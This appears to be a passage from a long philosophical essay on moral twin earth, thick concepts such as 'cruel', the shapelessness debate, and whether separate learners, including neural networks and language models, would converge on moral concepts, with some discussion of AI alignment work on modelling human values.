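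Defenders of response-dependence who use this argument against Boyd risk undermining their own view. *Moral Kombat* describes the argument's general form, which threatens any theory on which local facts about a community fix the meaning of its moral words. A community's reactions are such facts. Sean Holland extended the argument to theories that compare moral properties with secondary qualities. Some of these theories imply that we and Koons's aliens, with their "schmorality", do not really disagree. *Problems for moral twin earth arguments* argues that Holland's extension works only because he aimed it at a direct response-dependent account of value.

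### Can Boyd accept the intuition?

Some defenders of Boyd complain that the story leaves out too much. If the twins have the same needs as we do, the same cluster of goods could regulate their word, and it is puzzling that something else regulates it instead. If their needs are very different, it is less obvious that we disagree with them.

David Copp tried to keep both a naturalistic theory and the sense that the twins disagree. One way to do this is to suggest that the properties regulating the two vocabularies differ in detail but have similar functions. The human eye and the octopus eye have different structures, but we call both "eyes" because they do the same job. Perhaps "right" names whatever does a certain job in a society, and maximising happiness does it on Earth while keeping to duties does it on Moral Twin Earth. Horgan and Timmons (2000), in *Copping out on moral twin earth*,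 answered that Copp's efforts only make the difficulty more obvious. An objector can imagine a planet on which the word tracks something with a different function. At some point we would stop regarding the word as a moral one, but it is not clear that this would happen before we stopped sensing a disagreement.

Heimir Geirsson's *Moral Twin Earth, Intuitions, and Kind Terms* suggests that people can disagree without referring to the same thing. If one parent says "Let him stay up" and the other says "Put him to bed", they disagree, though neither has stated a fact that the other denies. On this view, we can hear a genuine moral disagreement between the planets and still hold that their words refer to different properties. But a realist who accepts this concedes that the twins could be in conflict about what to do while each says something true.

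Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, in *Good on Twin Earth*, rejects part of the comparison with water, because we let chemists tell us what water is but don't think scientists should tell us what justice is. We change our minds about justice because our moral theory has changed, and scientific findings matter only where that theory makes them relevant. He proposes that normatively significant kinds regulate moral beliefs, and that these need not be the kinds that matter in causal explanation. This defends realism but weakens the convergence argument, because a learner that groups things in order to predict and explain them would have no particular reason to arrive at the normatively significant groupings.

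### Is the intuition evidence?

In *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, Janice Dowell (2014) grants, for the sake of argument, that people have the intuition, but questions whether it proves anything. Linguists rely on speakers' judgements about a language they speak, whereas this intuition is about whether English speakers could disagree with people whose language nobody on Earth has ever spoken. Dowell also finds a flaw in how Horgan and Timmons tell the story. They say that the twins use the terms "good" and "right", but if those are our words, with our meanings, the answer is already settled. She therefore calls the twins' words "G" and "R".

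Philosophers usually defend the intuition by pointing out that they trust similar judgements about Putnam's water. Dowell replies that those judgements need justification too. Judgements about imaginary planets would be good evidence if understanding a word meant tacitly knowing what it would apply to in every situation anyone might describe, but she thinks this requires too much of speakers, given what is known about how people learn language. In her view, a theory of meaning is an empirical theory, like a theory in biology, and biologists do not test their theories by asking laypeople which processes seem biological.

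Her argument helps Boyd answer the objection but gives his view no new support. It also hurts some of his rivals as much as it helps him, because several of them count their ability to explain the intuition as an advantage. Her argument may also not apply to other versions of the objection. *The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument* presents a version about a single thinker, which doesn't require a judgment about whether two communities disagree.

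Park (2018), in *Moral Twin Earth*, surveyed people to find out whether they have the intuition at all. He rewrote the story at the reading level of a sixteen-year-old and asked whether the Earthling and the twin are talking about the same thing or different things.

| Sample | People | Same thing | Different things | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 116 | 28% | 70% | 2% |
| Singapore | 102 | 38% | 62% | 0% |
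| Philosophers with PhDs | 53 | 40% | 41% | 19% |

Horgan and Timmons's argument needed most people to answer "the same thing". Most of the non-philosophers instead gave the answer that a causal theory predicts, that the two speakers mean different things, and the philosophers split evenly. These were preliminary results posted on a blog while Park was still trying to replicate them. The question also didn't ask about disagreement, and a respondent who thinks that the speakers mean different things may, like Geirsson, still think that they disagree. A commenter on the post added that people are comfortable holding inconsistent beliefs about such matters. Still, the answers fit with Pölzler and Wright's survey in *Anti-Realist Pluralism* (2019), in which most participants denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues. People who deny this may see no need for speakers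 on the two planets to be talking about the same thing.

The water half of the comparison is shaky too. Across four experiments, Tobia, Newman and Knobe, in *Water is and is not H2O*, found that people tend to say XYZ is water in one sense but not in another. Wisdom (2021), in *A dose of reality for moral twin earth*, likewise found that English speakers treat words for natural kinds less uniformly than Horgan and Timmons require. Koch and Wiegmann, in *Folk Intuitions about Reference Change and the Causal Theory of Reference*, gave people stories in which a community keeps applying a word such as "salt" to the wrong substance, and found that people thought the word's reference had changed. This fits Boyd's account, on which a community's continuing use of a word matters more than how the word began. The thought experiment seems to me inconclusive, though Horgan and Timmons have continued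 to defend the intuition, most directly in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, which argues against Jorn Sonderholm.

### Properties that are easier to refer to

On another reply, the twins do disagree, and they refer to the same property because of **reference magnetism**, an idea from David Lewis. Suppose the only limit on what our words refer to were that the sentences we hold true come out true. Then "cow" could refer to jelly beans, provided that "mammal" referred to some collection that included all the jelly beans and the rest of the language shifted to match (Sider 2022, *Dasgupta's Detonation*). Lewis therefore added a requirement that the right interpretation also assign words, as far as possible, to natural properties, the ones that account for real resemblances and causal powers.

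Mark van Roojen, and later Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson, applied the idea to moral words. If one property is a much better candidate for reference than similar properties, "right" can refer to it on both planets, even though the use of the word on one or both planets fits it imperfectly. The Earthling and the twin then really disagree, and at least one of them is mistaken.

This raises the question of what makes a moral property a good candidate. Lewis's perfectly natural properties are the few fundamental ones, and rightness is presumably not among them, though he allowed that naturalness comes in degrees. Van Roojen proposes that a property can be natural relative to a field of inquiry, as a species is natural for biology but not for particle physics.

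If rightness were natural independently of ethics, a learner might discover it while studying something else, as it would discover electrons. If rightness is natural only relative to ethics, a learner would notice it only if it were already doing ethics. In that case, two communities of moral reasoners might converge, which realists would welcome, but a machine that had learned only to predict photographs or the weather would have no tendency to converge with them.

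### Rival normative concepts

Even if all human communities use their moral words to refer to the same property, other possible communities might not. In *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017), Matti Eklund asks us to imagine a community with a concept that does for its members exactly what "ought" does for us. It settles what to do, and they blame themselves when they fail to live up to it. But it applies to different actions. If we say that people ought to keep a promise, and they use their concept to say the opposite, both claims may be true. If we ask which concept is better, or which one people ought to use, we are using our own words, and they could ask the same question with theirs and get a different answer.

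Someone who thinks that reality itself favours certain ways of acting will want to rule out rival concepts that have the role of "ought" but refer to different properties. Eklund considers the idea that a concept's role in guiding action determines what it refers to, so that any concept with the role of "ought" must pick out the same property. The idea is attractive, but it needs an explanation of why that role should single out one property among many, and the causal theory of reference does not supply one.

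The problem remains even when everyone knows all the facts. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) considers a visitor to Moral Twin Earth who has mastered both sets of concepts and has knowledge in terms of each, but still has to decide which set to consult. Acting on the wrong set would, in practice, be about as bad as having false moral beliefs. This version of the problem does not rest on judgements about what anyone's words mean, so Dowell's criticism does not apply to it.

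Future AI systems could put people in a similar position. In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) discusses the possibility of an AI with its own ethics, by which he means a system that derives moral principles, intends to follow them and revises them when they conflict. Such a system might know precisely what human beings call "good" but use a different concept to decide what to do. Boyd had already written that there could be nonhuman thinking systems that understood the facts about goodness but were indifferent to them.

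### How the two classifications cross

A moral word can name a natural kind, as Boyd thought, and also be response-dependent, as the objection to convergence requires. This is possible because "natural kind" describes the grouping the word picks out, while "response-dependent" describes the concept it expresses.

| | The things covered share a natural basis | They share little apart from our interest in them |
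|---|---|---|
| **Human reactions fix what the concept covers** | Smelling of rotten eggs | Funny, perhaps |
| **Human reactions do not fix it** | Gold; nutritious | Footwear under $100 |

Something smells of rotten eggs if it would smell that way to people, but most things with that smell give off hydrogen sulphide or similar sulphur compounds. A chemist with no sense of smell could therefore identify most of them. Sinhababu's *From Moral Twin Earth to Pleasure in Eden* makes a similar proposal about morality. It holds that feelings such as guilt, horror and admiration represent objective properties, and that moral concepts apply to those properties. Sinhababu uses this to explain how humans and aliens could disagree about morality.

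The concept "nutritious", by contrast, depends on facts about human beings without being response-dependent. Cows live on grass but people would starve on it, so a learner that knew everything about grass but nothing about human digestion could not tell whether grass was nutritious for people. People's reactions, however, don't affect whether a food is nutritious. Liver would nourish people who hated it, and sailors with scurvy needed vitamin C long before anyone had heard of it. Paul Bloomfield's *Of Goodness and Healthiness* defends moral realism by comparing goodness with health, and goodness on Boyd's account also depends on human beings without being response-dependent.

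It does not belong there entirely, because some of the needs on Boyd's list are psychological. A companion who bores you does not satisfy your need for friendship. A learner would therefore have to study the feelings of the people affected, just as it would have to on Koons's account to avoid cruelty. On Boyd's theory, however, the reactions of someone judging the case are only evidence.

If Boyd is right, a capable learner with plenty of time among human beings and access to their medicine and history ought to find the cluster, because people's needs and the arrangements that meet them explain so much of what people do. It would not have to share our feelings. Boyd thinks that most people recognise others' good and harm through sympathy, but that someone could use a powerful theory of human psychology instead. He suspects that some con artists already do.

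The learner would still depend on human beings for almost everything it knew about goodness. Human needs exist only where there are humans, so the learner could not discover them by studying stars or crystals. As with red, it could also find the cluster without learning which word people use for it. Human life contains other clusters that hold together and have large effects, such as the wealth, rank and connections that help powerful families stay powerful. To tell which cluster regulates the word, the learner would need a record of how people use the word and correct one another. In an addendum, Boyd says that the cluster can change over time and remain the same kind, as a species does when it evolves. A record that stopped at some date might therefore leave the learner with an old version of the cluster.

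Boyd worked out his theory only for "good" and set aside obligation and justice, which he treated as derived from it. A learner that had his cluster of properties could probably tell that deleting the child's simulated pet was bad, because it would understand attachment and grief. It would still have to work out whether the deletion was cruel.

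## Thick concepts and whether an outsider can learn them

Boyd thought a learner could find out what is good for people by studying their needs. "Cruel" covers far fewer acts than "bad", and people draw finer distinctions with it. In "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981), John McDowell argued that anyone who stands wholly outside a community's concerns cannot learn some of its evaluative words. If "cruel" is one of those words, a machine that cannot understand why people mind cruelty will misjudge new cases, however many old ones it has examined.

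### McDowell's outsider

McDowell was arguing against non-cognitivism, the view that moral words mainly express attitudes and do not state facts. A non-cognitivist has to explain why "cruel" also seems to describe things. R. M. Hare answered that the word's meaning has two parts. Someone who calls an act cruel says it has certain features, which a person could list without evaluating anything, and condemns it for having them. On Hare's view, the listed features alone determine which acts the word covers.

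Suppose a woman lives among people who use the word "cruel", but she doesn't share their dislike of cruelty and never tries to understand it. On Hare's account, she could still observe which acts they call cruel, work out the relevant features, and predict what they would say about a new act. McDowell accepted that an observer might predict a community's usage without sharing its attitude, which in his example was admiration for some virtue. But he doubted that an observer could always do so without even beginning "to make sense of their admiration".

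Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, reconstructs the reasoning in four premises.

1. People genuinely apply at least some moral concepts, and are not just venting feelings when they do so.
2. If non-cognitivism is true, genuinely applying a concept means picking out a kind of thing that natural science could recognise.
3. If a concept picks out such a kind, the outsider could in principle learn what it covers.
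4. There is at least one genuine moral concept whose coverage the outsider could not learn, even in principle.

The last two premises imply that some genuine moral concept does not pick out a scientific kind. A non-cognitivist would then have to say that people do not genuinely apply that concept. This contradicts the first premise, so non-cognitivism is false.

The fourth premise is the contentious one. It rests mostly on what people feel inclined to say about the imaginary observer, and examples are meant to strengthen that inclination. Margaret Little observed that a person might be cruel by kicking a dog, teasing someone who is easily hurt, or forgetting to invite a friend to a party. A doctor who performs a spinal tap also causes pain, but is not being cruel. Kirchin (2017), in *Thick Evaluation*, describes an adult who refuses to share chocolate with a small child who badly wants it.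 The refusal may be cruel, or it may be kind if the adult is worried about the child's teeth. If someone has just hurt the child's feelings, it may be kinder to share the chocolate after all. An observer who recorded only "child asks, adult refuses" would have the same entry under both "cruel" and "kind". If she also recorded the concern about teeth, she would still leave out the hurt feelings.

McDowell also drew on Wittgenstein's discussion of rules, according to which no record of how people have used a word fixes how they must use it next. Blomberg thinks this does the argument more harm than good. If it is true, an observer who had found the right scientific kind would still have no guarantee about the next case, and the third premise fails.

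The argument also applies to fewer theories than its defenders sometimes suppose. Someone might analyse "cruel" as roughly "bad because of the suffering it inflicts", so that an observer has to judge whether the suffering makes the act bad before she can apply the word. On that analysis "cruel" still has two parts, but the evaluative part helps determine what the word covers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* points out that an outsider who failed to learn such a word would have to be a very strange person, with no grasp of "morally good" or "bad" even in imagination. A machine that had never met human beings would lack that grasp.

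### What it means to call cruelty shapeless

The idea behind the fourth premise is usually called shapelessness, a name that comes from Simon Blackburn, who defended non-cognitivism against McDowell. Debbie Roberts explains a concept's shape as the real similarity shared by all and only the things that fall under it. "Gold" has a shape, because all gold and only gold consists of atoms with 79 protons. The claim about "cruel" is that cruel acts share an evaluative similarity, their cruelty, but no non-evaluative similarity that sets them apart.

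Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the claim. The weak form is about meaning. It says that understanding the word "cruel" does not by itself give anyone a non-evaluative description that fits all cruel acts and no others. The strong form is about the acts themselves. It says that no non-evaluative similarity unites them, not even one that people might discover later. Boyd could accept the weak claim about "good", since he thought that people had to discover the cluster of human goods, as chemists had to discover that water is H2O. Only the strong claim conflicts with his theory and challenges the idea that value concepts mark groupings in the world.

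Even the strong claim is easily confused with two others.

| Claim about cruel acts | What it implies about them | What it means for a learner |
|---|---|---|
| No pattern exists | Apart from their cruelty, nothing unites them | Studying the acts by themselves will never produce the grouping |
| No pattern can be stated | Something unites them, but it is too complicated for any definition | A learner that does not work from definitions may still pick it up |
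| No pattern is visible without the evaluative interest | Something unites them, but nobody without the interest would single it out | The learner will miss the grouping until somebody supplies examples |

McDowell's wording shifts between these. He says that there may be no way of grouping the acts that is "expressible" in non-evaluative terms, and also that a person may need to understand the evaluative word to see why the acts belong together. Väyrynen holds that a pattern too complex for language or thought is still a pattern, so "cruel" is not shapeless just because nobody can define it. The claim about what a person can see recalls the creature that itched near certain particles, and so had a reason to notice a real property that physicists would overlook.

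Much also depends on the vocabulary the outsider may use. Kirchin remarks that people who discuss the argument rarely say whether she may record only limb movements or intentions as well. Cruel acts are very unlikely to have anything in common as movements. If she may record what each person felt, knew and wanted, she gets much further, because she can see that the doctor wanted to help and that the person who teased knew it would hurt. But she would still have trouble with the forgotten invitation, because the host intended nothing.

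### Must there be a pattern to learn?

In 2000 Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued that the acts we call cruel must share some non-evaluative pattern. People meet only a limited number of cruel acts while learning the word, but they go on to apply it to acts unlike any they have met, and they often agree with one another. They could do this only if they had picked up on something that the new acts share with the old ones. If the acts shared nothing, learning the word would be like memorising a list of random numbers, which gives no way to work out whether another number belongs on it.

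Defenders of shapelessness reply that the acts do share a feature, cruelty, and that this is what people recognize. Kirchin prefers this answer because it fits the experience of a competent speaker, who feels that she is following the pattern of cruelty, not consulting a hidden list of other features.

The reply may not go far enough. When a woman sees a man tease his brother, her finite brain turns light and sound into the verdict that he is being cruel. So some procedure leads from non-evaluative inputs to verdicts of cruelty, and Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right to that extent. But the procedure depends on her own concerns, including what she minds and how she imagines the brother's feelings. Perhaps all that cruel acts have in common is that they set off this procedure in people like her. In that case a learner could reproduce the pattern only by modelling those people, as we would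 expect if "cruel" were response-dependent.

Blackburn's answer to McDowell reaches much the same conclusion. If calling an act cruel expresses a reaction to it, there is no reason to expect the things that provoke the reaction to have anything else in common, any more than the things that make people laugh do. In each case one can still separate the attitude from the features that provoked it. A non-cognitivist can therefore accept shapelessness, and Blomberg lists Blackburn among those who reject the second premise, which ties genuine concepts to scientific kinds. According to Kirchin, Blackburn's work also suggests a more cautious answer, that a descriptive pattern may exist even if people can articulate it only poorly.

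Kirchin is sympathetic to the idea that evaluative concepts are shapeless but finds the evidence for it poor. He asks what would follow if there were only 20,005 ways for an act to be kind, and the same question applies to "cruel". Diligent people with enough time could list them all, so the concept could be captured in descriptive terms. The argument for shapelessness therefore requires infinitely many *ways* of being cruel, which is a stronger claim than that there could be infinitely many cruel acts. The only support for this claim is examples like the chocolate one, which mainly persuade people who already suspect that the list never ends. He concludes that philosophers have not shown that evaluative concepts are shapeless, or even that they probably are.

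He does defend the more modest claim that thick concepts could be shapeless and that nobody will ever be able to rule this out. An outsider with a complete and correct list of the ways to be cruel could not know that it was complete, so she should be nervous about every new case. Ordinary speakers are not nervous, which suggests to him that they don't rely on such a list. He admits that this argument is not conclusive, since their confidence might be misplaced. Someone testing a machine would have the same reason to be nervous. Even if the machine agreed with people about ten thousand cases, a new case might still contain a fact, like the hurt feelings in the chocolate story, that reverses people's verdict but not the machine's.

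Väyrynen questions what shapelessness would prove even if it were true. Roberts and others think it best explains why the outsider fails and reveals something special about evaluation. But philosophers have also failed to define "horse" or "red" without using those words or equivalents. The same may be true of "painful", which is not an evaluative word, and of biologists' terms for anatomical structures, which can survive changes in the genes and developmental processes that produce them. So if nobody can say what cruel acts have in common without using the word "cruel", this shows at most that cruelty does not reduce to something else.

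The failure to define "cruel" does not show that separate learners would fail to converge on it. "Horse" also resists definition, yet we would expect separate learners to group horses together. Someone who thinks "cruel" is different has to show that cruel acts share no similarity that a learner would have reason to notice.

### A network in the outsider's place

McDowell's outsider is hypothetical, since any real anthropologist has her own values and probably a word much like "cruel". A neural network could come much closer to being such an outsider if engineers trained it only on silent films of village life in which the villagers had labelled each scene "cruel" or "not cruel".

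Such a network would not need a definition. Training adjusts its internal numbers until its verdicts match the labels, and engineers usually cannot read a rule off those numbers afterward. So even if no pattern can be stated, that would not prevent the network from learning the word, just as it does not prevent a child from learning it without being able to define it.

The network would also have an advantage over the outsider Kirchin describes, who follows an insider around and lists the features of each act. Unless the insider tells her which features matter, any new case may surprise her, even one that differs only trivially from an old case. The network's representations place a new scene close to some of the old ones, so it can apply their labels to the new scene.

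Whether the network extends the concept correctly to new scenes depends on which scenes its representations place close together. On silent film, an adult who refuses a child chocolate out of spite looks almost the same as one who is thinking of the child's teeth, so the two scenes would be close together but have opposite labels. More labels would teach the network to separate that pair, perhaps by some detail of the adult's face, but that would not help it with the forgotten invitation. If the cruel scenes had nothing visible in common, the network would have to keep memorising exceptions, and the information this requires can be measured in bits.

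Suppose the engineers then add sound, and the network learns to follow what the villagers say. In one scene, a woman complains that her host knew she would find out about the party, and the host apologises. Remarks like these show which facts the villagers think relevant and why, so the network can begin to group scenes by what people mind. It would probably do much better, but it would no longer be McDowell's outsider, because it would be making sense of the villagers' concerns, or doing something that served as well.

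It is therefore hard to see what result would count against McDowell. If the network with sound succeeded, his defenders could say that it had learned the concerns, and if the silent one succeeded, they could say that it must have worked them out from the labels. There is no agreed test for whether a network has made sense of a concern or has found a way to label the scenes correctly without doing so. The difference between the networks doesn't matter for the convergence argument, though, because the villagers supplied the labels in both cases. Without labels or sound, nothing would lead a network to sort the scenes into cruel and not cruel.

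### Applying the word without endorsing it

Bernard Williams accepted McDowell's argument but thought that an ethnographer could understand a community's evaluative words without adopting its values. She has to "grasp imaginatively" what the words are for, by supposing for the moment that she cares about what the insiders care about and asking what she would say then.

In an imaginary village, people call it cruel to wake a sleeping dog. A visitor finds this absurd. Then she learns that the villagers think of sleep as the only time when a creature is free of its troubles. She can now predict that they will also call it cruel to wake a baby, and perhaps to mention a widow's husband to her while she is enjoying herself at a wedding. The widow's case need not resemble any earlier one. The visitor can predict it because she understands why the villagers use the word as they do, though she may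 still think that the dog does not mind being woken.

The outsider might do this by simulating the villagers, using her own capacity for pity as a model of theirs, as visitors to other cultures presumably do. Kirchin suspects that an outsider who succeeds this way had evaluative concepts quite similar to the insiders' from the start, and that she is turning into an insider. But she may not need to simulate the villagers, since she might instead reason from a theory of what they want and fear, as Boyd's con artists do. Hare described a "hard-bitten person" who can recognise the qualities that other people call kind, though he does not value them himself. When he meets someone with slightly different qualities, he predicts whether other people would call that person kind by asking whether they would value those qualities too.

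Blomberg objects that Hare assumes what McDowell denies, that the word already has a purely descriptive sense for the hard-bitten man to start from. That seems a fair complaint about Hare as a defender of two-part meanings. But the example still shows something about learning, because the hard-bitten man succeeds by thinking about what other people value, which McDowell's outsider refuses to do. A machine could also learn by thinking about what other people value.

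McDowell can allow that cruel acts may share a non-evaluative feature, that of offending people who have certain concerns. "The villagers hate to see someone's troubles brought back" is a statement of psychology, and it evaluates nothing. This does not rescue Hare, because McDowell was asking whether there is always a feature that is there "independently of anyone's value experience being as it is", and a feature defined by people's concerns is not independent in that way. If his argument succeeds, it still leaves open that an outsider could learn "cruel" through human psychology.

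Predicting what people will call cruel is also different from knowing what is cruel. Väyrynen notes that McDowell and Roberts describe the outsider as trying to match the usage of insiders, who can be wrong. A system that learned the word from people who enjoyed bear-baiting might correctly predict that they would not call it cruel. But it could not predict that their descendants would call it cruel unless it understood that the word expresses a concern about suffering and noticed that bears suffer.

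Jonathan Dancy thinks that some thick concepts get their point from a human interest, and that people cannot grasp what these concepts cover without engaging with that interest. He also resists the view that a thick concept is a description with an evaluation attached, because he thinks the two were never separate parts. On his view, someone who sees that bear-baiting is cruel already sees something about the response it merits. His view does not obviously settle whether a machine with a good theory of human interests would count as engaging with them in his sense.

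### Thick concepts in AI research

Much of the research on aligning AI systems avoids evaluative concepts. It represents people's values as preferences, and their preferences as a single number that the system tries to maximize. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object that preference is a very thin notion, because it ranks one option above another and leaves out why. Suppose two boys both prefer not to tease a classmate, one because it would be cruel and the other because the classmate has a large brother. Their preferences match, but the second boy's would change if the brother moved away.

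One remedy is to treat qualities such as "cruel" and "helpful" as features of an option, score each one, and add up the scores. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this is an improvement but still too simple, because people do not perceive such qualities directly. To judge whether an action was helpful, one has to infer what the other person was trying to do and whether the action contributed to it. To judge whether a research paper is novel, one has to compare it with what the field already knows. "Cruel" seems to be similar, since a judge has to estimate what the victim felt, what the agent knew, and whether the pain served a purpose the victim would accept.

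The account of "helpful" differs from McDowell's claim, although on both views evaluative concepts do not reduce to something simpler. The account gives a statable recipe, which an outsider with a good theory of other minds could follow. The concept is difficult because goals are hidden and have to be inferred. If "cruel" works like that, a capable learner that understood people could compute it without coming to share anyone's outlook. If the recipe for "cruel" always needs another evaluative word, such as "needless" pain or a "reasonable" purpose, McDowell's problem remains.

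Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose to model human decisions in three stages, which amounts to a thick model of value. First, a separate procedure evaluates the options under each evaluative concept. Another procedure then weighs the results against each other where it can, and leaves some options unranked where it cannot. The last stage chooses an action. If a child needs a painful treatment, the model would keep the judgement that the treatment is frightening for her separate from the judgement that it will help her, and could record how someone traded one against the other, information that a single number would lose.

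They doubted that a system could learn the evaluation procedures just by watching what people choose, because choices carry too little information about the concepts behind them. They found language models more promising, since a model that imitates human text seems to pick up how words such as "cruel" relate to other words. But they thought that such models alone would represent people poorly, and wanted to place the models' knowledge of words inside a more explicit model of human reasoning. That judgement relied on research from 2022 to 2024, when language models were much worse at reasoning than they are now. The paper also does not test its three proposed stages in an experiment.

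A programmer who writes a procedure for applying "cruel" by hand must state a rule, and if no one can state the rule that people follow, the procedure will give wrong answers in unexpected cases. A rule that checked for pain in the victim would find none in the deleted simulated pet, and might never check the child. If a language model supplies the procedure, nobody has to state the rule, but the system will understand cruelty only as well as the model has learned to from people.

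## When agreement is evidence about the world

Agreement supports a claim about something only if that thing helps explain why the parties agree. Two newspapers that report the same fire are better evidence than one, unless both copied the story from a press agency. Similarly, if two networks learn the word "cruel" from the same villagers, they will probably agree about new cases. Their agreement will be good evidence about the villagers, but poor evidence that cruelty exists apart from the villagers' reactions.

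The second premise of the convergence argument is an explanation of this sort: networks agree because some groupings fit the world better than others. Philosophers have devised several ways to test such explanations, mostly to decide how far ethics resembles science.

### Williams on science and ethics

Williams asked in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985, ch. 8) what would explain people's agreement if they reached it. He thought the best explanation in science "involves the idea that the answer represents how things are". For example, chemists in different countries agree that every gold atom has 79 protons because every gold atom does. He saw no coherent hope of agreement with that kind of explanation in ethics, at least for very general judgements.

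He accepted that everyone might one day share a single ethical outlook, perhaps because of trade, conquest or common human needs. But they would not have reached it by finding out how the world is, as the chemists did with gold.

The contrast rests on what Williams called the absolute conception of the world, a description that depends as little as possible on the peculiarities of whoever gives it. Investigators very unlike us could arrive at it, but they would have no reason to arrive at our descriptions of colour, which suit human eyes. The absolute conception should still be able to explain colour vision, and Williams thought that this explanation leaves our trust in our eyes intact, since they evolved to present physical objects in reliable and useful ways. He doubted that explanations from history and social science would leave our trust in our ethical beliefs intact. So he thought value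 and colour differ in this respect even if both depend on human responses.

Thick concepts complicate the contrast. Williams allowed that the members of a close-knit traditional society could know that an act was cruel, or fell under their nearest equivalent concept, and agree because they all applied that concept competently. But outside investigators who did not use the concept would have no reason to agree with them.

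### Wright's tests

People who disagree about ethics will usually also disagree about how to explain moral agreement. Wright therefore looked for tests of objectivity that do not take sides at the start. In *Truth in Ethics*, Wright (1995) says that the habit of comparing ethics unfavourably with mathematics and physics is no doubt as old as moral philosophy. Elsewhere, Wright compares what people want from objectivity to a climber's wish for a mountain that can be climbed but is also "a real mountain, not some sort of reification of aspects of ourselves".

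One test is whether a subject has **cognitive command**, which in Wright's account means we can know in advance that any disagreement within it involves some cognitive shortcoming. When two people disagree about whether a train has left, one of them has an old timetable, a bad view of the platform or a muddled memory. But if they disagree about whether rhubarb is delicious, it seems possible that neither has made a mistake.

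It is unclear how ethics does on this test. A utilitarian and a Kantian who disagree about a kind lie may know the same facts and reason equally well. A realist will say that one of them has missed something, while an expressivist (a non-cognitivist such as Blackburn) will say that they only have different attitudes. Wright (1998), in *Comrades against Quietism*, quotes Blackburn's doubt that anyone can settle which description is right without relying on the same considerations that suggest expressivism.

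The test may also be too easy to pass. Wright suggests that in some subjects a true statement is one that people could justify and go on justifying however much they learned. On that account, two people who disagree about whether rhubarb tastes good disagree about what the evidence supports. One of them must have misread the evidence or overlooked some of it, so even taste has cognitive command.

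Another of Wright's tests, the **width of cosmological role**, is more useful here. It concerns how much else the facts help to explain. His example in *Truth and Objectivity* (1992) is the wetness of some rocks. It can explain why someone believes that the rocks are wet, why a small child who has touched them is interested in his hands, why a walker slipped, and why lichen grows there. Only the first involves a belief about wetness. Moral facts seemed to Wright to have a much narrower role, because they explain things only through what people think and feel about them.

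The range of things a property affects matters for machines because a learner finds out about it through its effects. Learners studying lichen, road accidents and laundry would all need the concept of wetness. If the effects of cruelty all pass through human attitudes, only a learner that studies humans will need the concept of cruelty.

### Do moral facts explain anything else?

Gilbert Harman had raised a similar question in *The Nature of Morality* (1977). A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks "there goes a proton". If she is right, the proton helps explain why she thought so. Now suppose you turn a corner, see some young hoodlums set fire to a cat, and judge at once that the act is wrong. To explain your judgement we need the burning cat, your eyesight and your moral upbringing. Whether the act really is wrong seems to make no difference to that explanation.

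Nicholas Sturgeon replied in "Moral Explanations" (1985) that people use moral facts in explanations all the time. Hitler's depravity, for example, helps explain what he did. The historian Bernard DeVoto concluded that a naval officer named Woodworth had done so little to rescue a party of settlers trapped in the snow because he was just no good. Sturgeon also applied Harman's own test to the example of hoodlums setting fire to a cat. If the act had not been wrong, the hoodlums would have been doing something different, such as feeding the cat, and you would not have judged it wrong. Harman's argument depends on keeping the fire and removing only the wrongness. But if we kept the vapour trail and removed only the proton, the physicist would likewise still think there had been a proton.

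Harman answered that someone who thinks moral facts have no effects could accept what Sturgeon says about the cat, because wrongness might always accompany the features that cause the effects without causing anything itself.

The convergence argument depends on what a learner could predict better with the concept of cruelty than without it. Suppose a dog cowers whenever its owner comes home. "He has been cruel to it" is a good explanation. But the dog also cowers at the vet's, where nobody is cruel, so a learner would predict dogs' behavior better with the concepts of pain and fear.

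The concept of cruelty is more useful to a learner that predicts people. A man who enjoys hurting one animal is more likely to hurt another, so the learner might need to represent a character trait close to cruelty even if nobody ever condemned him. Sturgeon had this sort of explanation in mind. The exact boundaries of the human word, which include the forgotten invitation and exclude the spinal tap, would mainly help the learner predict how people respond to cruelty, such as who complains, apologises or calls the police.

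### Evolution as a rival explanation

In nearly every society, people think they owe more to their own children than to strangers. In "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006), Sharon Street argued that natural selection explains this agreement without assuming that the belief is true, because parents who felt this way left more surviving children. Philosophers call this kind of argument **evolutionary debunking**. Darwin had already speculated that if people lived under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

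Street's dilemma is for realists, who believe in moral truths independent of our attitudes. If selection had nothing to do with those truths, our beliefs would match them only by a remarkable coincidence. If realists say that selection favoured ancestors who could perceive moral truths, they are offering a scientific hypothesis, and it is worse than the simple one about parents. Our beliefs about lions are different, because we have to mention lions to explain why it was useful to believe that one was near.

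In reply, David Enoch accepts the evolutionary story but adds that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection pushed our ancestors towards beliefs that helped them survive, and if survival is good, many of those beliefs are roughly true, though no ancestor ever perceived a moral truth. Street objects that selection also gave us the belief that survival is good. A realist can answer that we also have to use our eyes to check our eyesight. Boyd could reply more directly that if goodness is a cluster of things that meet human needs, ancestors who noticed what helped and harmed their companions were noticing part of it, and that doing so may well have been useful.

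Street concluded that values depend on our evaluative attitudes, which leaves no independent truths that natural selection could have led us to miss. If debunking works, it therefore tends to support the view that value is response-dependent.

A language model learns from text by people who already believe that parents have special duties, so its agreement with them adds very little evidence that the duties exist. Wittgenstein compared a similar mistake to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that its reports are true.

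### Three pressures towards convergence

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis seems to offer better evidence from agreement, because it concerns networks that learned from different kinds of data. Huh and colleagues named it after Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things. They compare photographs and sentences to those shadows, and conjecture that networks are recovering the world that produces them.

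Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks and found that those that solved more of a set of 19 image tasks represented pictures more similarly to one another than weaker networks did. They also tested language models against vision models on 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its representations of the captions matched the vision models' representations of the pictures. The highest score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

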